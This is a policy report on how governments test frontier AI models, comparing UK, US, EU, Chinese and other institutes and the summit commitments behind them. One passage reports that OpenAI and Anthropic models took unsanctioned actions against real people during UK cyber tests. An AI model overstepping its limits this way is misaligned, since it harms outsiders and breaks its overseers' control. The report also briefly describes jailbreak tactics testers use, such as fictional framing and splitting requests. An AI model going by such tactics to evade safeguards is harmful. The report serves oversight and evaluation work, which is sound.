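# Frontier AI safety testing without a common international approach

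## Frontier models, safety testing and the promises of 2023

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, translate a contract and, increasingly, work through long jobs on a computer without human direction. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people use them nearly everywhere. Since late 2023, a number of governments have set up institutes to test the models for dangerous abilities. Several of these governments announced at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 that they would work together on testing. They did not agree on which models to test, who should test them, what methods to use, or what should happen when a model does badly.

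The definition of frontier AI is relative, which makes it hard to apply. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", plus narrow systems with harmful abilities, which might include a program that designs proteins. If "today" means November 2023, almost every serious model since then qualifies. If it means the current date, a model leaves the category when a better one arrives, even though it is no less dangerous. OpenAI took the second reading in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because its own newer models did better on many benchmarks, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). *Safety first* (2024), a critique from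 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that there is no agreed measure to settle such cases.

### What testers measure

Safety testing, or evaluation, covers what harm a model could do or enable, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when unsupervised.

Dangerous capability is the harm a model could do, or help someone do, without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) measures it partly through human uplift studies, as its leaders, Ilott and Leung, call them in *Our First Year*. These resemble randomised medical trials. Testers give ordinary people, such as novices or computer science students, a potentially harmful task and check whether access to the model makes them better at it. The institute also uses cheaper methods: automated sets of hundreds of questions, and sessions in which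 experts on a particular threat take the model through a scenario.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model or its users from doing harm, such as trained refusals and filters. A tester might take a request that the model refuses, such as one for working ransomware, and try to get an answer by presenting the request as a scene in a novel or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The important result is how much skill and time this takes.

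To test how a model behaves when acting alone, the tester gives it tools and a job and then does not intervene. The job might be to free up space on a company's server, with an instruction not to touch the backups. Afterwards, the tester reads the log to check whether the model left the backups alone and whether its account of the work was true.

A model can look dangerous on one of these measurements and safe on another. It may have extensive knowledge of pathogens but reliably refuse to share it, and a model that no user can trick may still break rules when it runs unattended. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that even all of these measurements together amount to a test of safety. A drug regulator can be fairly confident about how people will use a drug, but a tester of a general-purpose model cannot foresee the products that other firms will build on it, and a small later change to a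 product can undo the safety features that the tester examined. Ilott and Leung write that UK AISI never endorses a model as safe and that its results are not "government safety certificates".

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to test AI models that companies already test themselves. Developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

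### The two Bletchley texts

Two documents came out of Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and later accounts often run them together.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration covers risk broadly and warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it contains little on testing. The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to ensure those systems are safe, including by testing them. They listed evaluation metrics and testing tools among the things each country would develop under its own policies, and accepted from the outset that these approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

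The promise on testing is in a separate paper, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government issued as a chair's statement. Such a statement is the host's record of what participants recognised, and it carries less weight than a signed agreement. The participants were ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), the EU and ten companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). China did not take part. The participants acknowledged that frontier models should undergo tests for national security, safety and societal harms before and after deployment. Governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the models companies develop within their borders. Their stated "plan" was to promote consistent approaches, to share outcomes with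 countries where a model will be used (when sharing is safe and appropriate), and to develop shared standards "in due course".

The statement left almost every practical matter open. It contains no list of models, no threshold above which a model needs testing, no timetable, and nothing on what should follow from a bad result. The phrase "before deployment" is also vague. According to Fortune, British lawmakers were still asking Google in August 2025 to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. The participants gave the leading role in testing to the developer's home government, but the same paragraph preserved the responsibilities of governments in whose countries people use the model. An American model on sale in Britain could therefore be the responsibility of the American government, the British government, or both.

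Sunak (2023) went further in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announcing a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. The press mostly reported the spoken version. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* attributes the agreement to 27 governments, far more than took part in the testing statement, though it also warns that nobody had made clear which models would be tested, or when. Some participants wanted more at the time. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for widely accepted testing procedures, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability.

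### Whether companies gave early access in the first year

In June 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, as reported in DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). At the summit he welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen that access.

About half a year later, the arrangement seemed to be working poorly. According to a Politico investigation relayed in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only London-based Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model open to the public, without allowing time for British testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult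 to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. People at other companies mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and delaying releases.

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of four major developers had failed to provide the access UK AISI had asked for, and a House of Commons committee said it was "concerned", as Computer Weekly reported. Neither statement is further confirmation, because the institute was citing recent press reports and the committee referred to "suggestions". Both quite possibly trace back to the one Politico story.

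Access to models before release then improved. In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared models by then. That autumn the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of the model and gave Anthropic their findings before its release on 22 October, according to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models evaluated in the first year and named OpenAI among the companies that had worked with them. But UK AISI also tests models that are already public, and they did not say how many it had tested before release.

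No one has published a text of the companies' promises, so it is hard to tell whether any were broken. Accounts also differ on which companies were bound. Sunak named three in June 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter also included Meta. When pressed by readers, the newsletter's author concluded that there had probably been some verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. That seems about right for the first six months. Over the full year, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave early access to some models, but there is no public sign that Meta did.

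### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Formal support for testing was strongest at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they aimed for "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, a more modest goal than using the same methods. They also said they wanted to build an international network, which the institutes formed later that year.

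A day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The abilities that worried them most were helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, for example through deception or unauthorised self-replication. They planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines. Most importantly, they wanted proposals, in time for the next summit in France, for the thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. However, the wording on the basic duty to test had softened since Bletchley, from seeing that external evaluations take place to promoting them for models that could pose severe risks. China attended but did not join, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

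Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China, made their own pledge in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The same phrase applies to outside testing, so a company could skip a government evaluation it considered unnecessary without breaking its pledge. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies had signed up by February 2025.

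France held its summit in Paris that same month and called it the AI Action Summit. In the closing statement, participants commended the two earlier meetings, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and turned to access, jobs, energy and open models (AI Action Summit, 2025). The statement does not include the thresholds or anything on testing models. Fifty-eight countries, including China, were on the first list of signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

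The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi a year later, as did China and Russia. An early list of endorsers includes 87 countries, about three times as many as at Bletchley, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration does not mention frontier models or testing them, and the word "safety" does not appear. Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. According to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, the Indian IT minister called the summit a success and pointed to more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

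### Why attention moved to investment and adoption

The change of American president in January 2025 explains much of the retreat from the promises of 2023. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes an administration that suspected "AI safety" of being a cover for left-wing social policy, resented European regulation of American technology companies and wanted above all to stay ahead of China. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". In the following months, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Governments that had other disputes with Washington had little reason to press it on AI safety.

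But some of the dates do not fit, because France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, within weeks of Bletchley and a year before the American election. Kraus traces this to Mistral, the French AI start-up. One of its co-founders, a former minister, had warned that the cost of complying with EU law could kill the company. Given also the industry's growing revenues, the use of AI in the war in Ukraine, and many governments' fear of depending on American and Chinese models, the turn towards investment seems to have had more causes than it needed. Kraus offers an informed reading of events but cannot measure how much each factor contributed. Still, the French case suggests that summits would have drifted towards investment under another American president too, though more slowly.

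Kraus regards the shift as a gamble, but he also gives the best argument for it, that early rules can lock in the wrong thing. A requirement to test a model once, before release, assumes that the model stops changing at that point, but future systems may keep learning while in use. He also notes that several institutes kept testing together throughout. The summit texts are a poor guide to what governments' technical staff were doing, though they do show what heads of government wanted to be seen agreeing on.

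### Five kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation here means divergence between countries, and it can occur at five points in the testing of a model.

1. Coverage is the question of which models a country tests. Two governments that define the frontier differently will test different models, and GPT-4.1 shows how easily a widely used model can fall on one side of the line or the other.
2. Access is what testers get to work with, and when. Meta's position in 2024, that it answered to American rules only, would have left American testers with a claim on its models and British testers with none.
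3. Method is how they test. On the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet the American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", in the words of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), although both were examining the same model in the same period.
4. Results are a matter of who learns what. Anthropic said that the American institute had received the British findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Under the Bletchley statement governments only planned to share such findings, where appropriate, and UK AISI keeps some of its results from the public because they are sensitive.
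5. Consequences are what a bad result sets in motion. UK AISI had no legal power to stop a release when the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed it in 2024. The EU had by then chosen binding rules for the most capable models, with an office in the European Commission to enforce them.

A country can match its neighbours on one of these and differ on another. Fragmentation is also different from an absence of testing. If no government examines a model, that may be the most dangerous outcome of all, but it isn't fragmentation, because every country is treating the model the same way.

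### Divergence and its cause

People who complain about fragmented testing usually claim both that testing differs between countries and that it differs *because* the countries have no common approach. The second claim needs quite different evidence, even though it sounds like a restatement of the first.

Checking the descriptive claim requires comparing what two or more countries did with the same model in the same period, on each of the five points. Laws and published policies provide much of the evidence on coverage and consequences. Access and method are harder to compare because the relevant agreements and test reports are often confidential.

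The causal claim is that governments' testing would differ less if they had agreed on an approach. It could still differ because of unequal budgets and legal powers, disagreement among experts in a young science, military secrecy, or developers who prefer one government to another. The most useful evidence for the claim would be that countries' testing practices converge after they adopt a shared procedure, while those of other countries do not. Disagreement between testers within a single country would be evidence against it, because the lack of an international agreement would not explain that disagreement.

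The first year after Bletchley provides limited and mixed evidence for the causal claim. The claim best fits Meta's objection, which was about jurisdiction. If Britain and the United States had practised mutual recognition, each accepting the other's test results, a test in America would have served for both. But the two governments had already agreed to collaborate on testing when Meta raised the objection, so a general promise of cooperation did not persuade the company. Clark's complaint that early testing is hard to carry out would apply to a common test as much as to a national one. A shared test could ease worries about secrets and delay by involving fewer outsiders and only one wait, though a slow shared body could make the delay worse. The American and British institutes were cooperating closely but still chose separate tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

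The causation may also run the other way. Governments wrote their right to differ into the Bletchley Declaration before any of them had a settled testing programme. The pressures Kraus describes, including rivalry with China and protection of national companies, would make a government both reluctant to sign a common approach and inclined to test in its own way. If these pressures are the main reason governments test differently, an agreement would change less than its advocates expect.

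## The national institutes compared

Governments call their testing bodies institutes, centres, offices or associations, and some of them have very little in common. Britain runs a research laboratory. The United States has a small office that sits inside a standards agency and now works mostly on national security. The EU has a regulator, and China has an association of organisations that already existed. When two of these bodies treat a model differently, the reason may be that they have different jobs rather than that they lack a common approach.

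All the governments in the table except India and China founded the Network in 2024, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. "Unclear" means that the answer is not established, so an institute with that entry may well have staff, money or tests of its own. The budgets for Canada and Australia are the sums their governments initially promised.

| Government | Body and start | Parent | Staff and money | Main risks tested | Unreleased models | Publishes |
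|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI, November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Over 100 technical staff; £66m a year | Cyber and biological misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control, influence on people | Yes | Trends report, some model evaluations, research, testing software |
| United States | CAISI, November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Under a third of UK AISI's staff; $10m a year plus a loan | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse; flaws in Chinese models | Yes | Assessments of Chinese models, testing guidance |
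| EU | AI Office, 2024 | European Commission | About 145 staff, 35 to 40 of them on the most capable models | Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Can demand access to models since August 2026 | Code of practice for developers |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Harmful output, misinformation, privacy, security | Unclear | Guides to evaluation and to simulated attacks |
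| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | Safeguards in different languages | Unclear | Research and test reports |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years | Mainly funds research | Unclear | Research by grant holders |
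| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m | Emerging capabilities and harms | Unclear | Unclear |
| France | INESIA, January 2025 | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security | Draws on staff of existing agencies | National security risks, reliability | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kenya | No separate institute when it joined the Network in 2024 | None | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
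| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Works through universities | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | Unclear | Unclear |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | No single parent | Draws on member organisations | Varies by member | Unclear | Members publish separately |

Germany, Brazil and Israel have since set up institutes too, by CEPA's count.

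### UK AISI, a laboratory inside a ministry

Most of what UK AISI studies would be familiar to a safety team at an AI company. It lists cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy (whether a model can copy itself or do AI research unaided), influence over people's views, and society's resilience to AI. It also works on alignment (how to make models reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee a model that doesn't). An inspectorate would not normally do this kind of research on solutions. The institute pays outside researchers to do some of it, from a fund of more than £15 million, and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power.

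Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, reports £240 million in government funding for the institute in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. These may well be the same money, since £66 million a year adds up to £240 million in a little over three and a half years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. If the institute has to spread that over several years, its annual budget will rise by much less than £120 million.

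According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same budget also set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Another £165 million will go to work on biological threats. Britain now has several public bodies with a role in AI security, and UK AISI will have to divide the work with them.

UK AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. It found over a dozen ways to get OpenAI's GPT-5 to help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, UK AISI was the only tester outside the United States with access, and it published an evaluation within a week. CEPA adds that the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The gaps are a good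 reason to keep testing, but finding them in every model doesn't help anyone choose between models.

CEPA overstates the institute's openness when it writes that the institute publishes its methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source platform. Inspect is software that anyone can use to run evaluations, and the institute still withholds some results. UK AISI's first public analysis of trends across models, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out at the end of 2025, after two years of testing.

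In August 2026 the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and it changed its protocols (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). If a well-funded institute can lose control of a test, a government starting from scratch needs to pay for containment as well as testers. This probably makes the most demanding evaluations too expensive for several bodies in the table.

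When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, its remit narrowed. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including crime. In its review of that year, UK AISI called the new remit "clearer" and "more focused". But its current research list still includes influence on people's views, which is hard to study without getting close to questions of speech. Work on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and autonomy continued, and the change seems to have removed one peripheral subject without affecting the core of the programme.

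### CAISI, from standards to national security

The American institute, now called CAISI, began in the same month as the British one, under an executive order from President Biden. It was set up inside NIST, an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt voluntarily. NIST has little tradition of secrecy or enforcement. CAISI has since become quite secretive, but it has not gained any enforcement powers.

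Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called the first renaming, in June 2025, a sharp departure, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as more or less the same. FedScoop was closer on the methods, since CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But the choice of models changed, as the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese systems and publish the results.

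The first major product of that instruction was a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. Those findings would matter to any institute, but the evaluation also compared prices and counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". The security findings may be sound, but a foreign government would have reason to repeat the tests before relying on them.

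The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed less. A presidential order directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, but the order calls for officials to draft a possible replacement. The center kept its mandate, and the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as those of June 2025, with the new abbreviation in place of the old.

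CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). This total is hard to compare with UK AISI's 30 or so, which is the number of models tested, because a single model can go through several evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

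#### What CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. CAISI continued testing internally. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

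In July CAISI released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and NIST warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own systems can get round its safeguards. That month CAISI and UK AISI also jointly published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In October CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released for public comment on 24 November, gives draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user.

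None of these assesses a new American model, so the silence seems to apply only to American models. One possible explanation is security, because a report on a leading model's hacking skills could help an attacker. Another is protecting American companies, and the June order is consistent with either explanation.

CAISI also contributes to tests that other organisations publish. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test consists of 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they had recognised as open to misuse. Scale keeps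 the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

#### Money and influence

Comparisons of the American and British budgets differ, mostly because they count different funding. AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, gives the British institute almost six times CAISI's funding. It includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Congress has given CAISI the same $10 million for three fiscal years in a row, although there are now many more models and they are far more capable. A bill before the House would raise that to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the job will need closer to $100 million, according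 to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. The centre still had no permanent director in November. Two former officials told AP anonymously that by then the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope it will bring CAISI more money and attention.

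Transformer's harshest evidence against CAISI is that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This probably understates CAISI's contribution, because it works partly in classified settings and will have findings that companies can't publish. Its technical staff, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also have a strong reputation. But the difference suggests that UK AISI has been more useful to developers who want to fix safeguards before a launch.

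### The EU AI Office, a regulator with a small testing unit

Unlike the other two, the AI Office enforces a law. Testing is one way it checks whether a company has complied, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models and demand access to them for that purpose. The unit responsible, known inside the Commission as A3, covers four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

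Reports of A3's size differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that drew on Politico, gave 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. If all of them had joined A3, the unit would have doubled, but two months later the New York Times counted only about 40 people there, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The most likely explanation is that most of AP's 38 already worked in the unit. The whole AI Office has about 145 employees, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. That Swedish article estimates that supervising the most capable models alone will probably take more than 150.

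The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole AI Office also ran it while it prepared for enforcement. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a background in telecoms policy. He has no direct experience in AI safety. This may matter less at a regulator than at a laboratory, since much of the job is questioning companies and running procedures, but somebody in the unit has to be able to tell a good evaluation from a weak one.

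Chris Canal describes the European method in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. His company, EquiStamp, evaluates AI models and has worked with both the EU and British governments. Researchers start with a specific threat, such as a biological attack, and historical data on how such attacks have gone. They then measure how much a model increases an attacker's chances of success. The EU prefers several independent checks to a company's own assurances, and wants its thresholds based on peer-reviewed science. Canal sells evaluations, so he has a financial interest in independent checks. The approach is still sensible for a regulator that may have to defend its decisions in court, though peer review is slow compared with model development.

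### What China's association tests

China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025. It links organisations that already worked on AI, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. At first it mainly represented China in international discussions. It is unclear whether the association has tested any model in its own name.

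Its members have tested AI models. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of Chinese and Western models that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication, a list similar to UK AISI's. The academy in Beijing runs broader benchmarks, with more attention to harmful content. So at least some Chinese researchers test for the dangers that Western institutes worry about. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the results influence the government.

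Separately, a company must satisfy China's internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator's standards deal mainly with content, including political content, so "safety" can mean opposite things in China and the United States. CAISI marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating the Communist Party's version of events, while a model could do worse on a Chinese content check for contradicting it. A common test can't settle that disagreement, but the two countries could still exchange findings on pathogens.

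### The smaller institutes

France and India also built on existing institutions. INESIA, the French institute, coordinates agencies for cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation, and is not a separate legal entity. India's institute works through universities on projects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, which matter in a country where hundreds of millions of people use models trained mainly on languages other than their own. Canada gives much of its money to academic researchers. Its institute has the same initials, CAISI, as the American one.

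Australia's institute is the newest of the twelve and openly relies on the UK's. It is meant to monitor and test AI systems and share its findings, and a May 2026 agreement provides for joint research and staff exchanges with UK AISI, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Working with UK AISI is probably a better use of a modest budget than building a smaller version of it.

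The practical question for most of these bodies is whether they get access to a model before its release. The Mythos case is discouraging, because only one institute outside the United States had access. An institute without early access can test models after release, specialise in harms that appear in its own languages, or rely on what larger partners are willing to share.

### Testers who leave for the companies

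AI companies most want to hire the same people who can do this work. Canal told Axios that, several times, someone his firm was working with in the British government had left for "a great position at OpenAI" with two weeks' notice or less. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that recruiting evaluators is especially hard because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He proposed "tours of duty", in which experts would serve for a limited time. AP also reports departures from CAISI. In Brussels, the EU's fixed pay scales slow hiring.

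These examples do not show how often the institutes lose staff. Canal offers an anecdote from a contractor's point of view, and people also move from companies to the institutes. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, as did Christiano, and the British institute recruited heavily from Google DeepMind when it started. These moves keep testers up to date on how companies build models. But a tester who hopes to work at a company next year has a reason to be gentle with it now. Losing an experienced person at two weeks' notice also hurts a team of 36 far more than one of several hundred.

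### Duplication, specialisation or gaps

More bodies test for hacking than for any other risk. UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office all cover it, the Shanghai laboratory has tested for it, and the American government has added a classified process. Some of this work is duplicated, with scarce specialists in several capitals preparing similar exercises. The duplication can be useful, because testers who find a dozen holes in a model's safeguards can't know whether they have found them all, and a second team with different habits would probably find some that the first one missed. It is wasteful when the second team repeats the first one's work because it wasn't allowed to see the results.

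Manipulation gets much less attention. The risk is that a model might shift people's beliefs or decisions on a large scale, either deliberately or as a side effect of pleasing them. UK AISI studies it, and the EU lists it among its four main dangers. CAISI's mandate directs it towards "demonstrable risks", gives cyber, biological and chemical dangers as examples, and mentions malign influence only in connection with rival countries' systems. On that reading, an American model that was unusually good at manipulating voters or lonely teenagers would be outside the American institute's main tasks. Manipulation is also hard to test, because its effects may take months to show and a government that measures undue influence has to decide what counts as undue. An administration that accuses its predecessor of censorship is unlikely to want to make that decision.

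Tests of how agents behave in the real world are only partly developed. UK AISI works on control and autonomy, and the American guidance of October shows that CAISI takes the problem seriously. But Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard process for such tests. Evaluators used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it had made on the way. Private groups do some of this work. METR, in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can act and replicate on their own, and Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing whether they deceive. These groups depend on access that companies can limit or withdraw.

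The limited specialisation among the institutes seems mostly unplanned. CAISI has become the leading public source on Chinese models because the White House told it to study them. UK AISI's early funding and good relations with the companies made it the tester that developers credit with finding holes in safeguards. The two have an agreement to share research and model testing, which could develop into a proper division of labour, but only if each trusts the other's results enough to skip its own tests.

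A common international approach would not have prevented most of the differences between these two institutes. Congress set CAISI's budget, and the White House removed its director and halted its reports, all while the agreement with Britain was in force. An international approach is more likely to help with the neglect of manipulation, because a single institute with the right staff could test for it and share the results with the others, including those whose governments would never run such a test.

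## Which models the rules cover and what regulators can do

A government institute can insist on testing a model only if a law gives someone that right, and many institutes lack such a law. The EU has the widest powers. China can keep a chatbot off its domestic market. The American federal government mostly relies on requests, although in June 2026 it showed that it could follow a request with a much harsher measure. For each regime, it helps to know which models the rules cover, what testing they require, who checks, and what can happen afterwards.

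### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models with systemic risk, its legal category for the most capable. A model is presumed to fall into that category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a Commission release carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, restates this threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 420 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 420 billion × 20 trillion operations, or about 5×10^25, which is five times the threshold.

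Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training ends, without testing the model. But it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, a model that competed with leading American ones when it came out in late 2024, lists 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

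Developers who release a model's weights openly still have these duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that some open-source models are exempt from documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk. The release date matters more, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two equally capable models can have different obligations today because one came out a month earlier.

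#### What the developer must do

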